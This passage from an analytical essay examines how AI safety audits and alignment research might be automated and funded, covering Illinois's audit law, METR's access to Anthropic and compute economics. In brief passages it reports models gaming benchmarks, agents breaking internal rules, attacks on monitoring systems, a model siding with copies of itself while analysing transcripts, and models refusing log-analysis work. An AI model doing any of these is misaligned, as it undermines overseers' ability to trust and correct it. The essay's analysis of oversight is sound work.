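One approach is to train an agent on a similar task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new experiment to test whether a model is honest. With enough compute, the agent could practice on any number of predictions. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements, and nobody can directly check whether its new experiment is any better.

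The other approach, scalable oversight, breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can make more easily. In a debate, for example, two agents argue over a claim until a person has to settle only one decisive point. That works well if the claim follows logically from its parts. But a safety assessment involves many probabilities that may depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think current methods can't combine them satisfactorily. Some of the smaller questions would also remain hard, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another.

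The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes three kinds of research: work with a numerical score, normal empirical science (where researchers design experiments and interpret the results), and conceptual work, which relies much more on argument. Agents are easiest to train and check on the first kind. Carlsmith argues that automating the first two would also help with the third.

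Agents could help, for example, by running thousands of experiments on generalization, meaning how well what a model learns in one setting carries over to another. If the results let researchers predict when good judgment on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, people would not have to evaluate every conceptual argument themselves. Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith for this idea and list it among the approaches worth pursuing. They disagree with the optimists mainly about whether such predictions will be reliable enough in time.

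Anthropic's two experiments with agent researchers support the first part of Carlsmith's argument, since the agents did well where they had a score. They provide little evidence on whether that success carries over to conceptual work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on the second experiment, cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and cites Bowkis and colleagues for this concern.

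Researchers can start to test the question with problems that only seem hard to supervise. In one experiment, non-specialists could use agents to help them judge work that they couldn't judge alone but a specialist could judge easily, with the specialist's answer as the standard. Agents could also work on research questions whose answers were published after the agents' training data ended. With 100 questions and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. People would have to collect the questions and confirm the answers, but they could reuse the set on any model trained before the answers appeared.

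A high score would still leave some doubt, because people have only resolved questions where the evidence eventually became clear, and the most important questions about future models may not be like that. But a low score would be very informative, because there is no reason to trust an agent on open questions if it misjudges settled ones.

### Institutions as the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that structural barriers are the main limit on how much AI can speed up alignment research, and that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption that more capable models will speed up alignment research enough to keep pace with the danger. Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12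 months.

Suppose a round of research takes ten weeks. Agents can do eight weeks of the work, but people need the other two to agree on priorities, arrange access and act on the results. Even if agents finished their part instantly, a round would still take two weeks. A critical period of six months would then allow only 13 rounds, no matter how much compute a developer bought. Cutting the human part to one week would double that number.

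The Hugging Face investigators faced this kind of delay while waiting for a higher usage limit and missing transcripts, neither of which required a more intelligent model. But OpenAI supplied most of what they needed within weeks, so an organization can remove some barriers quickly when it has a strong reason to. Institutional barriers also didn't stop Anthropic's agents from trying hundreds of methods on small models. Institutions seem more likely to limit what happens afterward, when someone has to decide whether to trust a result and change a model because of it.

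One such institution would be a community of outsiders who can judge the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A good score on an alignment benchmark, for example, might only mean that the model learned during training to game it. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing much more evidence, as scientists do, and should publish as much of it as possible.

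Compute can help produce the evidence, as it did when Cotra and her colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack. Publishing that evidence would let many more people interpret it. Cotra notes that outside scientists bring a different perspective and have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do. Their mistakes should therefore overlap less with the developer's, which helps when the main worry is shared assumptions.

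Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. So outsiders can read METR's conclusions but can't check how it reached many of them.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Judging research also requires understanding it, and developers are handing more of the work to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures showing that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the output. A person can supervise and approve a result without understanding how it works. One OpenAI researcher wrote that he now barely looks at raw code.

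Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the people as well as their work. An auditor would choose a recent contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a developer trains its models, and question those responsible for it in a kind of oral exam, which might last 90 minutes. Contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer questions. The auditor would look for evidence that they understood the work when they approved it and did not just learn about it for the audit.

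Someone on the team would have to understand the design, the code and the research process in depth, and show that the team had examined the results carefully. The team wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts generally can't. If the team failed, the developer would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the contribution until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures could force the developer to withdraw affected releases.

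Auditors would need to examine only a sample. The calculation is the same as for finding a rare failure in a model, with audits in place of test runs. The table gives the figures Bodkin and colleagues calculated, with an illustrative labor estimate that assumes 40 hours per audit for everyone involved.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Human hours for 99% |
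|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 680 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 1,760 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 3,600 |

These numbers would stay the same even if agents increased the developer's output tenfold. Sampling works here because it aims to detect a general decline in understanding. Sampling would be a poor way to find a serious mistake that occurs in one contribution in a thousand.

The auditors would be hard to find. They would need as much technical skill as the specialists they question, enough time at the company to learn its methods, and access to its code and plans. They could use AI to prepare but would have to grade from their own understanding. Whoever runs comprehension audits would therefore compete with METR and other evaluators for the same few people.

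Most of the evidence for the proposal shows only that the problem is real. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. In randomized experiments they cite, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were not much faster on average. Another study found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision, so the prospect of an audit might improve understanding even in teams that are never audited. Fewer comments don't always mean less understanding, though, especially if automated checks now catch the minor errors that reviewers used to point out.

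A team could also understand every detail of ten experiments and still believe the mistaken theory behind all ten, just as physicists who believed in the aether understood their own work. Comprehension audits are better suited to catching mistakes that people would recognize if they looked closely, such as a file name that reveals the purpose of a test.

To pass the audits consistently, a developer would have to limit its research to what its staff can understand. Developers can now buy some of that research with compute, and the audits would, by design, make human labor the limit again. Compute could still loosen that limit if AI models became better at explaining their work, since contributors could study a result with a model's help before approving it, though they would have to take the exam without that help.

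## Independent audits: legal duties, access and who supplies the compute

Comprehension audits are only a proposal, but Illinois will require another kind of outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Agents could do much of the auditor's reading, but they can read only what the developer hands over, and the developer may also supply the agents.

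### What an Illinois auditor must examine

The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased models, and how it handles the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company.

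The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that made precise promises.

Agents could help with every part of the auditor's report:

| What the report must contain | What agents could do | What people would still have to do |
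|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer substantially complied | Compare the framework with internal records | Decide what counts as substantial |
| Material deviations and the reasons for them | Find skipped steps, such as a release without a review | Question staff and judge their reasons |
| An assessment of internal controls | Summarize policies and past decisions | Find out whether safety staff can really stop a release |
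| Certified results | Draft the text | Sign it |

The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone who took part and any conflicts of interest they have. The developer must give the state three contacts, one of them responsible for answering official inquiries. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough power. These provisions don't limit the share of the reading that AI agents may do. How many hours people spend on an audit will depend largely on how much checking the lead auditor wants to do before signing.

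The Act gives the lead auditor little reason to be careful. Its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers. An auditor that signs a careless report risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws.

An auditor must have demonstrated competence and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so auditors have no comparable standard for this, the hardest part of the subject.

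California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but neither requires annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. A developer's own staff can write a framework or an incident report with as much help from agents as they like, but an audit takes time from outsiders with the right skills, and there are few of them.

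### Access that compute can't replace

An outsider with enough money can test a public model millions of times, but the tests wouldn't reveal how many times the developer's agents had broken its rules internally, or how its unreleased models behave.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a proposal from October 2026, sets out three areas for developers and METR to study together, all of which depend on records that only the developer has. On alignment, METR would analyze a developer's internal incidents and investigate whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. It would also examine whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

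Even a small gap in an auditor's access can hide a developer's worst incidents. Suppose the auditor receives 99% of the developer's transcripts. If the missing 1% is random, the auditor has a 99% chance of holding the transcript of any particular incident. If the developer has held back the 1% that contains its worst incidents, the auditor has none of them, and rereading the rest won't help. The auditor therefore needs to know how the developer selected the transcripts, which usually means talking to the people who did it and examining the systems that store the transcripts.

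The Act entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can make them work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These rules could matter a great deal for an auditor that relies on agents, because if transcripts can't leave the premises, the auditor can't send them to a model running elsewhere. The obvious alternative is to run the developer's model on the developer's systems.

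MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot to make access both deep and secure, run by AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time.

METR's recent work on Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary:

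| Work published in 2026 | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of model access | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the misalignment chapter, October | The internal risk report only | Could redact it or veto publication |
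| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests of its own. In October, Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments, and they expected the terms to be different in future.

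Some of those terms had already changed. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. They have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

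Evaluators inside a company can ask questions as they arise and can notice that a dataset exists before anyone offers it to them. The Hugging Face investigators needed a third visit to learn that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, which someone working alongside OpenAI's staff might have learned in an afternoon. The disadvantage is that inside evaluators work every day with the people they are evaluating, on the company's equipment.

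### The right to publish

METR's November assessment took about two and a half full-time staff, or the equivalent, eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, three times what METR spent on its two exercises attacking monitoring systems combined. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

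Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report revealed uncertainty that testing could not have. The public version described the gain in research speed from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Both versions are consistent with the same estimate, but a reader of the public one would have been more confident that the gain was less than twofold.

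Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Bot Mutiny describes a benchmark analysis that gives an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods. Readers may need the redacted evidence to understand why METR settled on about 2.

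METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

The Illinois law probably wouldn't have made the redacted evidence public. The developer publishes the audit report, and the audit provisions don't give the auditor a right to publish its own account. The developer may remove trade secrets, which would often include research methods that could help a competitor, and information that affects security. It must keep the original and describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Even the copy that state officials can request may contain redactions.

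An evaluator with deeper access may also be able to publish a smaller share of what it learns. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, for which the reviewers had seen one document, but it redacted a great deal from the November assessment, which drew on confidential data about how Anthropic builds its models. A developer can reasonably want to protect such data, and publishing some of it could speed up the research that worries METR.

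But without the evidence, outsiders can't judge the evaluators either. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish only verdicts, developers can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She also acknowledges that the report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code. When agents do most of the reading, the prompts are a large part of the method. Publishing them would help outsiders check for leading questions, even when the transcripts must stay secret.

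### Auditing a company with its own tokens

METR accepts tokens but not payment from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic supplied the tokens for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyze data. METR's policy on cash is stricter than the Illinois law, which would allow a developer to pay it. The law's audit provisions don't mention tokens.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority of a bank regulator:

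- METR refuses cash but accepts tokens, which are worth cash and are the main thing AI companies sell.
- Its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and it shares a research center with some of them.
- Its recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the research organization RAND. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, financed that program.
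- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The value of the tokens is probably the smallest of these problems. METR can't pay salaries with them, and Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell them. METR could also have bought the $400,000 of usage in the Hugging Face investigation, since that is about 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026. Longer investigations at over $10 million each would be harder to fund, since seven would use up the whole amount.

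Depending on the company for tokens is more worrying than receiving something valuable from it. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI eventually raised the team's rate limit tenfold. Had it refused, the investigators could have made only a tenth as many passes through the transcripts in the same time. A company could exert this kind of influence without threatening anyone, just by responding slowly to a request for more usage, and outsiders would find it hard to tell obstruction from an ordinary shortage of chips. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include not depending financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. An evaluator that can't finish its analysis without the company's tokens arguably fails the operational part.

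Auditors may also be using the company's own model to read the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agents it was analyzing, some of which were copies of itself. This matters more when an auditor has a thousand transcripts and no time to read them than when the data are benchmark scores and headcounts, which a person can check. A company that runs the model could also see the auditors' questions, unless their agreement prevents it, and learn what they suspect before they are ready to raise it.

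Gyges's point about staff makes the dependence harder to escape. A team of six at Anthropic is about a sixth of METR's 35 employees, and teams of that size at five developers would take 30 of them. METR can compensate for its size by having agents do more of the work, but then it needs more tokens, which would increase its dependence unless they came from somewhere else.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report are some evidence that METR is willing to criticize a company that supplies it. But readers can't see criticisms that METR decided not to make. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot covering several companies, discloses that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also discloses that METR contested relatively few redactions and offered companies a "silent exit option". If companies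 can leave an assessment unannounced, the published results may look better than the full set would. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer disclosure standards.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis. Even without the veto, Anthropic could still withdraw access. The Illinois law will partly fix this by requiring developers to have an auditor, but each developer will still choose its own auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

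### Other ways to supply the compute

The simplest remedy is a better contract, signed before the audit starts, in which the developer commits to providing a fixed amount of usage and a minimum rate limit, and agrees not to look at the auditor's queries. This would remove most of the developer's power to slow the audit down. However, the auditor would still be using the developer's model, and might need more usage than agreed partway through.

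Auditors could also use donations to buy their own usage. They would then not depend on free usage that a developer could withdraw, although the developer could still set rate limits if they used its model. Donors can have interests too, as in Gyges's complaint about the RAND money, and a large investigation may cost more than most donors will give.

**A levy** on developers would raise more, and no single developer could cut off the money. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. If ten developers split the cost of one $10 million investigation a year, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If every developer had its own $10 million investigation each year, that company would pay 2%. But the fee covers only administration, so legislators would have to extend it, and a public body would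 have to decide which auditors get the money and how much compute they need. That body would need some of the same technical experts that auditors are short of.

Public compute would let auditors run models on chips that no developer controls. They would need a model with downloadable weights, and that model may be less capable than the one they are auditing. The transcripts would also have to leave the developer's premises, unless the government installed its chips there.

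Developers have good reasons to worry about sharing data with auditors. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a substantial bill. Two months later, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR (2026) believes that neither group got any sensitive information. It called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An auditor that holds confidential transcripts from several developers would be a more attractive target than METR was then.

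Another company's model could read the transcripts instead, so that no model would be judging its own copies. It might still miss the same problems as the developer's model, or refuse the work, as two Claude models did when Hall and Thompson asked them to assess logs. The bigger obstacle is that the developer would be sending its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor. A cloud provider that hosts both companies' models might be able to keep the transcripts from the competitor, but the developer would have to trust the provider.

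An auditor could use the second model to check only a random sample of the transcripts. If the developer's model wrongly cleared 5% of them, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one of these errors. If the transcripts were as long as those from the Hugging Face incident, having another model read 100 of them once would cost about $740 at the input price of Claude Fable 5.2. People would then have to examine only the cases where the two models disagreed. It would also be easier for a developer to approve sending out 100 transcripts than its whole archive, but the auditor would have to choose the sample.

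## How much assurance could be bought, and what would still be scarce

METR expects a two-month investigation to cost over $10 million. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* (2026), an author at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, urges funders to back projects that can each turn $100 million or more of compute into safety. How much assurance that money would buy depends on how much human judgment the work still needs.

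### Grants that grow with results

The author thinks very capable AI may arrive soon and wants funders to aim for $1 billion to $50 billion a year of safety spending within two or three years. Higher salaries and faster hiring can't absorb that much money in that time, so a large share of it would have to pay for automated labor. The author also wants funders to announce the program publicly, because after years of cautious grants, few applicants would think to ask for such sums.

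The proposal includes an example of a grant in three stages:

| Stage | Compute and scaling | Staff and overhead | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $2 million | Spending more produces more safety |
| 2 | $10 million | $4 million | The trend continues with little or no sign of diminishing returns |
| 3 | $100 million | $8 million | The results are worth using at AI developers |

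The team plots the money it spends against a measure of safety agreed with the funder. The measure might be the number of distinct, seriously misaligned concepts that agents find inside a model, with an expert judging how serious they are. Successful teams would have to publish their methods. They could then help AI developers adopt those methods, or try to scale up to $1 billion.

The author suggests five kinds of project:

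- **Monitoring:** planting artificial failures in real agent transcripts to create millions of examples, and improving monitors by pitting them against automated attackers
- **Audits from the outside:** building a more realistic and varied successor to Petri that can make use of more compute
- **Audits of a model's internals:** having agents search for misaligned concepts as well as bad behavior
- **Tests of what models tend to do:** combining a library of realistic situations with a list of feared failures to produce a large grid of tests
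- **Conceptual research:** getting agents to produce good ideas about alignment, which the author calls "the holy grail"

An earlier post from Apollo Research, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguishes automating a procedure that people designed from automating the research itself, including coming up with ideas. The first four projects mostly do the first. The grant proposal is much less confident about automating conceptual research, because current models seem bad at it and progress might also help capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The Apollo post's author considers monitoring one of the most obvious candidates for automation. Apollo has a commercial interest in this view, since the post discloses that it is building a monitoring product, but monitoring also has unusually clear scores to improve.

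The third stage leaves little money for people. At $2 for a standard Petri audit, including the judge, $100 million would pay for 50 million audits. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have 500,000 harmless transcripts to read. At 15 minutes each and $100 an hour, the reading would cost $12.5 million, more than the $8 million for staff and overhead. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would cost $1.25 million. A team would therefore need a much better judge to spend the larger grant usefully.

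### Objections to the grants

One commenter worried mainly about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. The commenter argued that $100 million is a significant fraction of all the money available for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, so a good score would have to mean solving a significant fraction of the problem. The commenter also doubted the example measure. Even a well-behaved model needs some concept of terrible behavior to recognize it, so finding that concept doesn't show that the model is misaligned.

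The author accepts that teams may end up gaming every measure, but says this would be useful evidence that a program should stop. That evidence helps only if the funder notices the gaming. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark, the gains barely carried over to other benchmarks, yet a plot of spending against scores on that benchmark would have looked like a success. A funder could protect itself by keeping a second set of tests hidden from the team, as Chen and colleagues did.

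Commenters also disagreed about whether the grants would take money from other safety work. One said funders have enough for both, and another replied that a large funder is limited by the staff time needed to decide on grants rather than by money. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Scott Alexander recalls hearing that grantmakers need to be fairly senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. One large grant takes less of their time than a hundred small ones, but somebody still has to judge at every stage whether the plotted measure is relevant to safety.

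Another commenter asked what an outside group could offer that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could not, since the internal team would have better models and more compute. The requirement to publish partly answers this, because it would let every developer use the result. Another objection was that separate grants would encourage organizations to work alone on their own measures, when small teams might achieve more by collaborating openly.

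### Current spending on safety

These grants would be very large by philanthropic standards. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million on its entire 2025 call for technical safety research, with more available for good applications. The third stage of one grant would cost 2.7 times that $40 million.

For a leading AI developer, $100 million is a much smaller sum. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a rough breakdown of how the company uses its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that about 6% of the company's research and development compute went to safety research in the week of July 13 to 20.

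If half of the third-quarter spending was for research and development, 6% of that half is about $300 million, and a $100 million grant would equal about one month of Anthropic's safety research compute. Half is a guess, but not an unreasonable one. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research was about 60% of the two combined.

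Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative. It excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute used to run safety classifiers. The percentage is also a poor measure of total effort, because safety research tends to need less compute than training a leading model. Published research is an imperfect measure too. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of Anthropic's published research has fallen steadily, but the company may just be publishing more about its products.

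### Where the compute would come from

At $3 an hour for an H200 chip, $100 million would rent about 3,800 chips for a year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, a slightly older chip, in the third quarter of 2026. An independent group also wouldn't have to rent from a rival of the companies it studies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

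Access to the best closed models is harder to secure because their developers control it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, even a well-funded safety team may run into rate limits, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The larger sums in the grant proposal could also affect the market. Spending $50 billion a year on safety work would exceed Anthropic's current compute spending, which is close to $40 billion annualized.

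A developer that wants to do more safety work, such as audits, already has the chips, but it has to take them from serving paying customers or training the next model. Compute costs reached 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by moving compute out of capabilities research. Their illustration of a company's allocation shows how large a change they have in mind:

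| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards, other research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

Customers receive most of the freed compute in this example, so the plan costs the company less than shutting chips down would. The last category still almost doubles. Under a similar proposal from the think tank IFP, compute and talent would move to wider use of AI or to safety research if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold.

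Dean and Larsen would have companies log every computing job, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Any job that improves capabilities at all would count as capabilities research, even if it also helped safety. This rule would prevent a company from relabeling its main research as safety, but it would also count some useful safety work against it.

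Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic tracks its compute partly because it is one of the easier inputs for outsiders to verify. Verification is still hard. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An auditor could then easily tell 66% from 20%. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it exceeds the 4% that non-capabilities research receives in the example without pacing, so an auditor might be unable to tell whether a company had kept a promise to double its safety research.

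### Whether AI labor helps safety more than capabilities

Even without extra compute, safety research might gain more from AI workers than capabilities research would. Capabilities researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work, while much safety research can use smaller ones. If AI labor suddenly became abundant, capabilities research might therefore run short of chips sooner.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

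labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, 3.5 times as much labor roughly doubles progress. Kwa similarly guessed that Anthropic's overall research would run at twice its normal speed when its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Nobody has estimated the exponents for safety. If they were 0.8 for labor and 0.2 for compute, ten times as much labor would speed up safety research 6.3-fold, compared with 3.5-fold for capabilities research.

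The advantage would disappear if developers assigned most of the new workers to capabilities research. With these exponents, 28 times as much capabilities labor would produce the same 6.3-fold speedup. More chips would have a similar effect, since capabilities research with ten times the labor and four times the compute would speed up 6.6-fold. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Tadepalli argues that AI labor gives a company a strong incentive to buy more research compute. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. On that view, limiting research compute would slow capabilities research considerably, even if AI workers kept improving.

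Some safety research also needs a lot of compute. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the internals of models, once estimated that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet with their method would take much more compute than training the model had. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says safety may also be harder to speed up because it is more difficult to measure, especially if models hide their misbehavior. The barriers described in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* would also remain no matter how many AI workers a team had.

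One of Anthropic's figures might be relevant to the dispute, but news reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety research accounts for about 12% of the compute in AI-driven research, twice its share of all research compute. This would suggest that safety teams already rely on agents more heavily than other teams do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research accounts for about 12% of all research compute, which would not show how much safety teams rely on agents.

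Safety may plausibly gain more per AI worker, but how developers allocate those workers probably matters more. Developers have assigned only a few percent of their human staff to safety and may well divide their AI agents the same way. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Either measure would shift the balance toward safety more reliably than counting on safety to gain more from each AI worker.

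### What happens when search becomes cheap

The price of AI work has been falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. The decline was about 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

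In a hypothetical safety job, search by agents costs $80 and human judgment costs $20, for 12 minutes at $100 an hour. The price of search falls 13-fold a year, and the amount of search and judgment each job needs stays the same.

| | Search | Judgment | Total | Judgment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $80.00 | $20 | $100.00 | 20% |
| After one year | $6.15 | $20 | $26.15 | 76% |
| After two years | $0.47 | $20 | $20.47 | 98% |
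| After three years | $0.04 | $20 | $20.04 | Nearly 100% |

The job becomes 3.8 times cheaper in the first year, 1.3 times cheaper in the second and only 2% cheaper in the third. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly expected the cost of finished, checked AI work in general to fall much more slowly than the benchmark price, because the cost of finished work includes retries and paying the person who signs off.

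The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | After one year | After two years | Judgment's share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $26.15 | $20.47 | 98% |
| Search gets cheaper only 4.7-fold a year | $37.02 | $23.62 | 85% |
| Each job needs four times as much search every year | $44.62 | $27.57 | 73% |
| The judgment needed per job halves every year | $16.15 | $5.47 | 91% |
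| Extra search can replace some judgment (σ = 0.5) | $17.80 | $6.84 | 76% |

If prices fall more slowly, the saving arrives later but ends up almost as large, because the total cost can't go below $20 however cheap search becomes. Reducing the judgment each job needs makes much more difference. A team might do this by adding a second AI reviewer to remove false alarms, or by requiring agents to supply evidence that a person can check quickly. In the last row, search and judgment are no longer used in fixed proportions (σ = 0.5 in the production function), and the lowest possible cost drops from $20 to $4. A safety team would therefore gain more from being able to replace judgment with extra search than from another year of falling prices.

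A 13-fold fall in the price of search is too optimistic an assumption for safety work, for two reasons. First, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) measures the cost of getting the same performance as before, but an auditor often needs the newest model to keep up with the model it is testing. If the newest model always costs the same to run, the search bill doesn't fall at all. Second, the team has to run the system under study and can't replace it with a cheaper one. A reader of the article also pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of today's low prices may be subsidized.

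### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described in the 1960s how work that is hard to automate becomes more expensive relative to everything else. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did in the nineteenth century. Musicians' wages have still risen, because otherwise people would have left for industries where rising productivity had raised pay. Concerts therefore became more expensive.

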